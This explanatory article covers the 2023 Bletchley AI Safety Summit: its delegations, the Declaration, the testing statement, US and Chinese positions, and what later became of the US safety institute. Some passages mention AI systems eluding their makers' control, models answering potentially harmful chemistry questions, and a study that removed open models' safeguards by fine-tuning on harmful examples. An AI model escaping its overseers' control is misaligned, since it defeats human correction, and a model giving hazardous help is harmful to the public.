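# The heads of the foreign delegations at the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit and what they said

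## The summit and who led each delegation

The AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, was the first global summit on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister of the United Kingdom, called and hosted it. Representatives of 27 other countries attended, along with the European Union, the United Nations, the main AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. Kamala Harris and Gina Raimondo led the American delegation, Wu Zhaohui led the Chinese one, and Ursula von der Leyen and Věra Jourová led the European Union's. The organisers had planned for around 100 participants. About 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

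Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said he called the meeting because leaders should face the dangers of a new technology, even when that is difficult. In his view, until that week the world had no shared understanding of the risks, and only the companies that built new models were testing them for safety. The summit's two main documents correspond to these complaints, the Bletchley Declaration to the first and a statement on safety testing to the second.

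### Frontier AI

The British government focused the summit on what it called frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In 2023 these were mostly large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text to produce text. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. The definition has no fixed threshold, so the models it covers change as developers release stronger ones. The organisers also included some "narrow" AI systems, built for a single task, that could do serious harm.

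Officials focused on misuse and loss of control. Misuse covers cases such as an attacker using a model to help prepare a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Loss of control means that an advanced system departs from the values and intentions of the people meant to direct it. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for participants, officials also acknowledged misinformation, bias and mass automation as risks, but preferred to leave them to domestic policy and existing international processes.

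Some participants at Bletchley did not accept that division of labour. Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute chaired a first-day discussion of AI's effects on society. Her group regarded the social risks of existing frontier models as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", according to the session summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Harris argued for a wider definition of AI safety in a speech in London the same day.

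### Two days with different formats

The first day began with a plenary at which Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and several foreign delegates spoke, according to the UK government's official programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Eight roundtables followed. Four were about risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects on society. The other four were about what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The keynote speeches were livestreamed publicly. The roundtables were closed to the press, but their chairs summarised the discussions on a livestream at the end of the day, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*.

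On the second day Sunak gathered a much smaller group for two sessions. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023), senior representatives of governments and international bodies were to first discuss priorities for the next five years. Company heads, academics and civil society groups would then join a session on what to do in the coming year, including government testing of new models before release. Donelan and other British ministers meanwhile held separate roundtables with their foreign counterparts, so a delegate could be at Bletchley on 2 November without attending Sunak's sessions.

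In effect, the split let the host seek one agreement from everyone, including China, and a second, more specific one from what Sunak called "like-minded governments". The organisers of the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept the arrangement. They again invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the American policy institute CSIS.

### The heads of delegation

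The first day was mainly for ministers and the second for leaders, so some delegations had two heads. Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, spoke on the first day, and Harris, the vice president, represented the United States on the second. Jourová represented the European Commission, the EU's executive body, on the first day, and von der Leyen did so on the second. Singapore's prime minister joined by video while his communications minister attended in person.

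The table covers the main figures whose part in the summit government pages or news reports confirm. Offices are those of November 2023.

| Delegation | Head | Office | Day | How they took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Gina Raimondo | Secretary of Commerce | 1 November | Public speech |
| United States | Kamala Harris | Vice President | 2 November | Closed sessions, in person |
| China | Wu Zhaohui | Vice Minister of Science and Technology | 1 November; reports conflict about 2 November | Public speech |
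| European Union | Věra Jourová | Commission Vice-President for Values and Transparency | 1 November | Public remarks |
| European Union | Ursula von der Leyen | President of the Commission | 2 November | Closed session, in person |
| Italy | Giorgia Meloni | Prime Minister | 2 November | Closed session, in person |
| Japan | Fumio Kishida | Prime Minister | 2 November | Closed session, by video |
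| South Korea | Yoon Suk Yeol | President | 2 November | Closed session, by video |
| Singapore | Josephine Teo | Minister for Communications and Information | 1 November | Chaired a closed roundtable |
| Singapore | Lee Hsien Loong | Prime Minister | 2 November | Closed session, by video |
| Australia | Richard Marles | Deputy Prime Minister | 2 November | Closed session, in person |
| France | Bruno Le Maire | Minister for the Economy and Finance | 2 November | Closed session, in person |
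| Germany | Robert Habeck | Vice-Chancellor and Economy Minister | 2 November | Closed session, in person |
| Canada | François-Philippe Champagne | Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry | 1 November | Chaired a closed roundtable |
| Netherlands | Alexandra van Huffelen | Digital minister | 1 November | Closed roundtables, then comments to the press |

The Australian government's *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit* also lists Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, as a representative alongside Marles. Japan sent Komori Takuo, a parliamentary vice-minister, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023). The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) confirms that Kishida himself attended online from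 his office in Tokyo.

The names of those who attended the second day in person come largely from the group photograph. *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023), an AFP report in The Jordan Times, identifies Le Maire, Habeck, von der Leyen, Harris, Meloni and Marles in it, along with António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. AFP also reported that China was not invited to that day's more sensitive discussions, but Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, place Wu in the closed leaders' meetings.

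There is little evidence of what the leaders said to one another. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023), by the reporter travelling with Harris, describes her sitting to Sunak's right at a circular table with about half a dozen other leaders. Sunak spoke, but Harris did not speak before the room closed to the press. The account of her remarks came from a White House official, who told reporters what she "will emphasize", so it is an outline of what she planned to say. For several others, the public has short statements in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). Lee posted his thoughts on Facebook after the session. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (2023) summarized Yoon's address from Seoul. None of these is a transcript, and each shows what an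 office wanted the public to know.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The governments agreed the Declaration on the first day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, starts with the benefits of AI and familiar concerns such as privacy, fairness and bias, then turns to frontier AI. The governments agreed that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said this was partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the chance that frontier systems would amplify disinformation.

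The strongest sentence in the Bletchley Declaration is about the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments did not define "catastrophic", mention human extinction, or give a probability for such harm. A government could agree to this wording whether it had in mind an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control.

The commitments are modest. The signatories' agenda is to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, and to develop "respective risk-based policies" at home, which they accepted may differ with national circumstances and law. They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety,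 including through testing. They only "encourage" developers to provide "context-appropriate" transparency about dangerous capabilities.

The Declaration is not binding. It creates no body to monitor the signatories and sets no penalty for ignoring it. Donelan told AFP during the summit that the event was not meant to produce "a blueprint for global legislation".

The call for shared science led to one joint project, an international review of the research that is now called the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the review, as the government announced in *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The second full edition appeared in February 2026.

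### Why the number of parties varies

Reports put the number of parties to the Declaration at 27, 28 or 29. The official list has 29 entries: the European Union and 28 countries, including the United Kingdom. The counts differ mostly because some reports leave out the EU, the United Kingdom as host, or both.

The British government published two conflicting counts of the signatories on the day. Its *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) refers in one line to 28 countries "including the US, EU and China" and in another to 28 countries "as well as the EU". The second is correct, which makes 29 parties in total, or 27 foreign countries if the UK and the EU are excluded. The Australian government also gave a figure of 27 countries, but it was excluding itself, saying it had signed alongside "the EU and 27 countries". RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by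 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) reported 29 countries "as well as the EU", which counts the EU twice.

Lists of attendees can also mislead. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the guest list from the eve of the summit, also has 27 foreign governments, but it includes New Zealand instead of Chile. Chile went on to join the Declaration, and New Zealand had no representative at Bletchley. A week later, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications still included New Zealand and omitted Chile in its own list. The statement on Bengio's report has a different list again, which adds Mexico.

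The official page of the Declaration is marked "Updated 13 February 2025". The visible change is a note under the list of countries that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The original 29 names are the same as those in the British press release of 1 November 2023, and the passage on catastrophic harm matches the quotation there. The update therefore appears to have added a member without changing the substance. With New Zealand, 29 countries and the EU now support the Declaration.

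### The safety testing statement

The second day's testing agreement had far fewer parties than the Declaration. The government parties were ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China, India, Brazil and 15 other countries that had agreed the Declaration a day earlier were not parties. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) credited the testing agreement to 27 governments, which confuses it with the Declaration.

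According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that new frontier models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. Developers remain responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments accept a growing role in making sure that outsiders also evaluate models developed in their countries, including for risks to national security, public safety and society. They plan to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared methods and standards, and share results with other countries where a model will be used, if they can do so safely.

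Britain contributed its new AI safety institute, a government body for testing advanced models and developing ways to test them. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. Harris had announced an American institute the day before. According to the host's account in the Chair's Summary, the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models.

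The text Sunak called a "landmark agreement" is a chair's statement, in which the British government, as host, recorded what the participants had accepted. It is not a treaty, and it says only that governments "plan" to act, "depending on their circumstances" and under their own laws. No company promised to withhold a model that failed a test, and the text gives no government a new power to stop a release. Axios pointed out at the time that nobody had settled which models would be tested, or when. The same ten countries and the EU returned to the subject in May 2024, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which refers to the Bletchley text.

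## The United States: Harris on the range of AI risks, Raimondo on a safety institute

Harris gave her main statement on AI at the US Embassy in London on 1 November 2023, while Raimondo and the other ministers were at Bletchley Park. She spoke for about 15 minutes. Some reports place the speech at Bletchley, but she went there only the next day. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, put the audience at around 250 people from companies, civil society, universities and partner governments.

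### Harris's speech

Harris started with what AI could do for medicine, farming and the climate. According to the White House transcript, she then turned to the gravest dangers, naming cyberattacks on a scale never seen before and AI-designed bioweapons that "could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often call these threats existential because they could end humanity, and she agreed that they were profound and demanded global action.

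Harris said other threats were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". She described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes (fake images made with AI), and a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. After each example, she asked whether this was not existential for the person or family concerned. She then asked the same about democracy, if a flood of AI-made disinformation leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction.

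Harris drew on these cases to define AI safety, which she said must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", meaning threats to humanity as a whole and also to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. However, she gave no example of an AI system escaping human control, although the organisers had made loss of control one of the summit's two main subjects.

The rest of the speech was about who should act, and it relied on two recent American measures. One was an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directing federal agencies to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests.

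The other measure was a set of voluntary commitments that the White House began announcing in July 2023. By the time of the summit, 15 leading AI companies had promised to "red-team" their models (attack them as an adversary would, to find weaknesses), reduce harmful capabilities and protect the models from unauthorised release.

Harris called these commitments a "minimum" baseline and an initial step. Without regulation and strong oversight, she said, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies. She therefore wanted Congress to quickly pass "legislation that strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation", but she did not name a bill or say what the law should require of developers. She noted that existing privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies.

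### What she announced

Harris also brought several new initiatives, which the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023) describes in more detail:

- **A US AI Safety Institute** at NIST, the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. It would evaluate dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content.
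- **Thirty more countries behind American principles on military AI.** The principles, which Washington had issued in February 2023, include legal review, rigorous testing and compliance with the laws of war. Most of the 30 were European. Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore joined, but China, India and Brazil did not.
- **More than $200 million from ten philanthropies**, among them the Ford, MacArthur and Packard foundations, for work on democracy and rights, workers, transparency, innovation in the public interest and international rules.
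- **Draft rules for the government's own use of AI**, open for public comment. Agencies would have to assess the impact of systems that affect people's rights or safety, in areas such as health, policing and immigration, and give people a way to appeal.

The last item matched her examples most closely, because it would have given a person who lost federal benefits to a faulty algorithm somewhere to complain.

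### The dispute over what "AI safety" covers

The White House knew that Harris was taking a side in the debate. An official told the travelling reporters that "many voices" wanted governments to have "an overriding focus on the catastrophic threats", but did not say whose. Harris, the official said, would use her visit to argue that governments "can and must address both categories of harm". She had often asked of AI risks, "existential to whom?" Sunak did not publicly object, and when he received Harris at Downing Street that evening, he called her speech "incredibly significant".

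The case for a narrower definition is that time and expertise are scarce. In 2023, courts and regulators already dealt with discrimination and wrongful imprisonment, however badly, while frontier models lacked the outside testing that Sunak wanted. A definition that covers nearly every harm from AI also doesn't help officials decide what to do first. Harris made this harder by using "existential" for both the end of humanity and the ruin of one person's life. Extinction can't be undone, whereas a court can release a man it wrongly imprisoned.

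Her argument does not depend on the two kinds of harm being equally bad, though. Governments that worry about bioweapons also run police forces, health programmes and elections, so they cannot postpone one set of problems until they have solved the other. The next day, in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, Harris (2023) listed public safety, public education and public health among the priorities that give governments a special responsibility for AI.

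Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and supported Harris's emphasis on practical risks. He recalled in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that governments had spent years preparing for a "Cyber 9/11", a threat that turned out to be "close to non-existent", while ordinary software flaws allowed data theft on an industrial scale. He feared that talk of extinction would divert effort in the same way, and thought Harris had handled the tension "a little more deftly" than Sunak.

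Martin's reasoning also counts against a single wide definition. He saw disruption of the labour market, disinformation and control of military AI as largely separate problems with different remedies, and concluded that there is "no single such thing as AI safety". His comparison with the cyber scare looks weaker now than in 2023. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, refers to alarming accounts of AI systems eluding their makers' control, a kind of risk missing from Harris's examples. President Donald Trump then asked companies to join a voluntary safety pact in September 2026.

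It is unclear whether Harris changed any minds in the closed sessions. She said afterwards that part of the American role there had been "to require" some appreciation of the full spectrum of risks. When a reporter asked whether the other leaders were starting to agree with her, she replied that the American voice had been significant and that civil society had gained a place at the table, but she did not name a leader who had changed position. She did say that disinformation was one of the biggest concerns of most leaders she had spoken to.

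### Did Washington upstage its host?

Biden signed his order two days before the summit opened, and Harris announced an American institute while Sunak was promoting a British one. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI* reported suggestions that the order and the speech could overshadow the summit. A Downing Street source dismissed the idea, saying of Harris's visit, "It's all part of it."

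The White House wanted to lead. The official who briefed reporters said Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI", and in her speech she offered American domestic policy as a model for the world. This doesn't prove that the White House meant to embarrass Sunak. Martin saw the same events as a success for Britain, because a smaller country's summit had given the United States a deadline. The timing fits either reading, and both governments benefited from having two institutes that could work together.

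### Raimondo at Bletchley

Raimondo's speech was shorter than Harris's and closer to the host's agenda. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) told the plenary that delegates had come to address "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI". She said that people might misuse the systems and that the systems "may not operate as we intend". The second danger is closer to loss of control than anything in Harris's speech. Raimondo did not mention bias, deepfakes or wrongful imprisonment.

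She presented the companies' commitments and the order's reporting requirements as a combination. She said the new institute would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and provide places to test models for "known risks and emerging risks at the frontier". A consortium would bring in universities, companies and non-profit organisations. She also promised a formal partnership with Britain's institute.

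Harris and Raimondo described the same institute with different emphases. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) combined both, stating that the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". Their positions were compatible, but the institute started with a wide range of duties, from bioweapons to watermarks.

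Raimondo ended with a comparison to the nuclear age, when superpowers "came together to cooperate and formulate global mechanisms of assurance". She said nations could compete vigorously and still look for global solutions. China's delegation was at the summit, and her department ran the export controls that kept advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers. She acknowledged that AI is a more complex problem than nuclear weapons because it involves every nation and the private sector. She suggested sharing information, conducting joint research and eventually aligning policies, but did not propose an equivalent of nuclear inspections or arms treaties.

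### The institute under Biden

Work on the consortium began with a workshop at the Commerce Department on 17 November 2023, and NIST (2023) published the opening remarks. In April 2024 Raimondo and Donelan signed the promised agreement between the two institutes. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo called the agreement the culmination of her commitment at Bletchley. By then she had adopted Harris's language, saying the partners would work "across the full spectrum" of risks to national security and society.

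She also predicted a global network of government-backed scientific bodies. The Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The American and British institutes jointly tested a new model before its release, the kind of testing governments had discussed at Bletchley. Such tests depended on the companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the results.

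### New names and a new mission

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, ending the reporting requirement that Raimondo had praised. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI.

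Some supporters of regulation welcomed the change. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, approved of the focus on security and on evaluating both American and foreign models. In the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said the challenge for lawmakers was to give the centre enough resources and authority.

The institute was renamed a second time in autumn 2026, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had already adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The table compares the tasks the White House gave the institute in 2023 with those NIST now lists in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super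 Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| | US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | CAISSI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Dangerous capabilities, discrimination, loss of privacy, unlabelled AI content | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons; security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
| Work at home | Evaluations, guidelines, and technical guidance for regulators | Voluntary testing agreements, unclassified evaluations and voluntary standards |
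| Work abroad | Shared information and research with similar institutes | Resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; securing American dominance of standards |

The centre thus kept much of Raimondo's frontier agenda but little of what Harris had added to it. Its listed tasks still cover cyberattacks and bioweapons, which both Harris and the summit's organisers put first, but no longer cover discrimination or privacy.

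International cooperation continued but became more technical. The network of institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI, the British institute, attributed the new name to a shared commitment to rigorous methods. The network met in Seoul in July 2026. The British and American institutes also jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

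### Its powers and resources in 2026

CAISI works through agreements and has no power to demand a model for testing or to stop a release. It has more agreements than in 2024. In May 2026, MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the centre had renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The centre also does joint research with outside organisations. In October Scale AI announced a test of 600 chemistry questions, developed with the centre, that measures how much a model could help a novice with potentially dangerous work. The company keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them in advance. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that models usually answered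 a question even when they recognised that it had possible harmful uses.

The Associated Press described the centre as "tiny" and put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Collin Burns lost his post as the centre's director within days of his appointment in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which critics feared would expose its findings to political pressure. Others thought a closer connection to Trump might bring the centre prominence and money.

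The most sensitive testing has moved elsewhere. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine powerful new models before trusted partners receive them. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, leads the classified process. Its director helps set the threshold for which models count and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised this arrangement for lacking outside validation. The White House completed the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration has also gone beyond voluntary review. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according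 to the Congressional Research Service.

The centre also makes less of its own work public. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed accounts that the administration had told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's news list includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps a user, open for comment until February 2027. The list's 2026 assessments cover only Chinese models, so the public can read the centre's findings about DeepSeek or Z.ai more easily than its findings about the American models that companies submit to it.

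### What became of Harris's other initiatives

The draft rules for government use of AI became final in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced them in April 2025 with its own memorandum, which kept impact assessments for "high-impact" uses. More countries endorsed the military principles after the summit, bringing the total to more than 50 by the end of 2024. A change of president could not cancel the philanthropies' pledges, because the money was their own.

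Harris's call for legislation made the least progress. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described mandatory testing before release as a proposal in bills. The pact that Trump sought that September relied on what he called "tremendous self-policing", and his administration did not say how it would check whether companies complied. Harris had presented voluntary promises as the first step towards law, but three years later they were still the main federal approach.

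## China: Wu Zhaohui on equal rights, open release and human control

Wu Zhaohui spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November, on the same stage as Raimondo. As a vice minister of science and technology, he was junior to the leaders who came the next day, but he was also a computer scientist who had long researched AI. His official biography at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he now works, lists national prizes for invention and scientific progress.

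Before the summit, at a Beijing conference in June 2023, Wu said ChatGPT had brought forward the era of general AI and would lead a new industrial revolution. According to the news report translated in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, he also predicted that combining human and machine abilities would produce "superintelligence", which would become more valuable and more disruptive. Most of the speech, as reported, was about jobs, business models and growth. He ended by asking for international cooperation and "open sharing".

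Other Chinese participants came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* classes all of them as non-governmental, although the academy is a state institution.

### The argument over inviting China

Liz Truss, Sunak's Conservative predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him before the summit asking him to reconsider China's invitation. She wanted Britain to work with its allies rather than with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Other British lawmakers questioned whether a rival and military threat belonged in meetings about sensitive technology.

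Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" unless governments at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. Jeffrey Ding, a George Washington University professor who studies China's technology, similarly told Henshall that the invitation was important because China and the United States were the two major developers of frontier models (*Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, 2023).

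Truss's objection was about values, so an agreement on safety does not resolve it. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, told Henshall that China was using its advanced computer vision research for surveillance at home, perhaps contrary to principles it accepts abroad. But Sunak could want the Chinese government in a discussion of dangerous models without trusting it on surveillance. After China joined the Bletchley Declaration, he told reporters that the people who had opposed the invitation and those who had predicted that China would never agree to anything were both wrong.

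### Wu's speech and the Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, at a forum in Beijing on 18 October. Wu's speech two weeks later followed it closely. The table compares the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), with what Wu and his delegation said at Bletchley. Wu's words come from the official translation, which Coulter, Sandle and James quoted for Reuters, and from RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). The delegation's position on developing countries comes from *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

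| Subject | Bletchley, 1 November | The Initiative, 18 October |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | "Equal rights to develop and use AI" for countries "regardless of their size and scale" | The same rights, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system" |
| Open release | Share knowledge and make AI public "on open source terms" | The same request, "under open-source terms" |
| Testing | "A testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" | The same words, with tiered rules and a rapid response |
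| Control | "AI always remains under human control" | The same words, as a duty of developers, who should also make systems traceable and easier to explain |
| Developing countries | More representation, and smaller gaps in technology and governance | The same, plus "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" |
| International body | A "mechanism" with global participation | Discussions "within the United Nations framework" on a new institution |

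Nearly everything in Wu's speech was therefore settled policy. China had sent the Initiative to the UN secretary-general before the summit, with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Wu's main addition for Bletchley was an offer of more dialogue on AI safety "with all sides". He also spoke of an international mechanism but did not repeat the Initiative's reference to the United Nations, which suited a meeting that Britain had organised outside the UN.

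In the Initiative's harshest lines, China opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Neither the Reuters nor the Xinhua account of the summit includes these lines. If Wu also left them out, he softened the tone for his hosts without changing China's policy.

Wu's remarks on human control were close to the summit's concern about loss of control, but the quoted passages give no example of how people might lose control, or of a bioweapon or cyberattack. He also did not explain who would test AI systems or what would place a system at a higher risk level.

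Chinese rules from that autumn give some idea of what his government had in mind. A draft security standard of 11 October listed 31 risks to check for in chatbots and similar services. Testers would put 1,000 questions to a model and require acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. Concordia AI noted that the draft was mostly about political content, discrimination and privacy rather than frontier risks. The rules that Wu's ministry and nine other departments finished that month were closer to his point about control. They require independent experts to review some research before it begins, including work on highly autonomous systems that could endanger safety or health.

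### The points aimed at Washington

Two of Wu's points were also complaints about the United States. On 17 October 2023 Raimondo's department tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, blocking resale to China as well as direct sales. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of violating the principles of competition and a market economy.

Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, told Henshall that Wu was alluding to these controls when he spoke of every nation's right to develop AI. The Initiative's line about "unilateral coercive measures" supports that reading. Xi announced the Initiative a day after the tightening, but the original controls were already a year old, so the complaint was probably about the whole policy. Wu's wording also had a wider appeal, because a developing country with no chip industry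 could support equal rights to AI without taking China's side on semiconductors. The principle doesn't settle the dispute, because a right to develop AI doesn't oblige another country to sell the hardware.

Open release means publishing a model so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Drexel said this had historically been the norm and that China benefited from it, but that some people in the West were moving away from it because they feared misuse. The case for Wu's position is that open release lets countries and companies use and adapt large models they could not train themselves.

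The case against open release is that a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, and that users can remove its safeguards. A team from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara had just shown how easily users can do this. The team retrained several open models, including the Chinese models InternLM and Baichuan 2, on only 100 harmful examples, using one hour of a single processor's time. The models then produced harmful content but remained largely as useful as before. Wu called for both open release and lasting human control in his speech, but did not explain how a government could secure both.

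### Three views of cooperation

Drexel thought cooperation between China and the United States was unlikely. He told Henshall that Washington had "declared something close to economic war on China", particularly over AI. He added that American diplomats had often tried to separate shared problems such as climate change and space debris from the wider rivalry, but China had used them as leverage. He conceded that Chinese officials might be worried about advanced AI, but thought they might also see safety talks as a way to gain time for their own developers.

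Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, disagreed. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, when their relations were poor, so rivals can cooperate on a common interest without first settling their other disputes. He also doubted that export controls would be enough to govern AI in the long term.

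Ding explained why China had to be at the summit but did not predict what would follow. He noted that Baidu's Ernie Bot, the Chinese equivalent of ChatGPT, sometimes did worse than ChatGPT even in Chinese, but that heavy investment could soon change this. Drexel suggested that China might favour strict international rules if its leaders believed they could not keep up, but that reason for cooperating would weaken as Chinese companies caught up.

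### Was Wu at the meetings on 2 November?

Reuters first reported on 2 November that China's representatives "were not included in the second day of talks" (Sandle, Coulter et al.). When asked why he had not invited China to discuss testing, Sunak did not correct the premise and replied that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit.

The next day China's science ministry said that Wu had attended after all. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) described the event he attended as "a top-level ministerial meeting", and The Japan Times (2023) also carried the report. Wu had not appeared in the group photograph or the official handshakes. The ministry referred questions about this to the British government, whose spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. The ministry also declined to say why China had not joined the testing agreement.

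Wu was very probably at Bletchley on 2 November. His ministry said so on the record, Britain did not deny it, and *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* also places him in closed government meetings that day. It is less certain which meeting he attended. Reuters took it to be the small gathering Sunak chaired, but British ministers were holding separate talks with their counterparts at the same time. The statements are easiest to reconcile if Wu joined a discussion among governments and did not attend the session with companies on testing.

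Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg TV on 1 November that like-minded countries would hold some sessions together, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters suggested that protocol may also have been a reason, since a vice minister would have been sitting among presidents and prime ministers.

### Wu's new post and China's safety association

Wu later left the ministry to become a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and deputy secretary of its Communist Party leadership group. He is still an alternate member of the party's Central Committee.

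The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, giving several better-known Chinese advocates of AI safety a formal organisation. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

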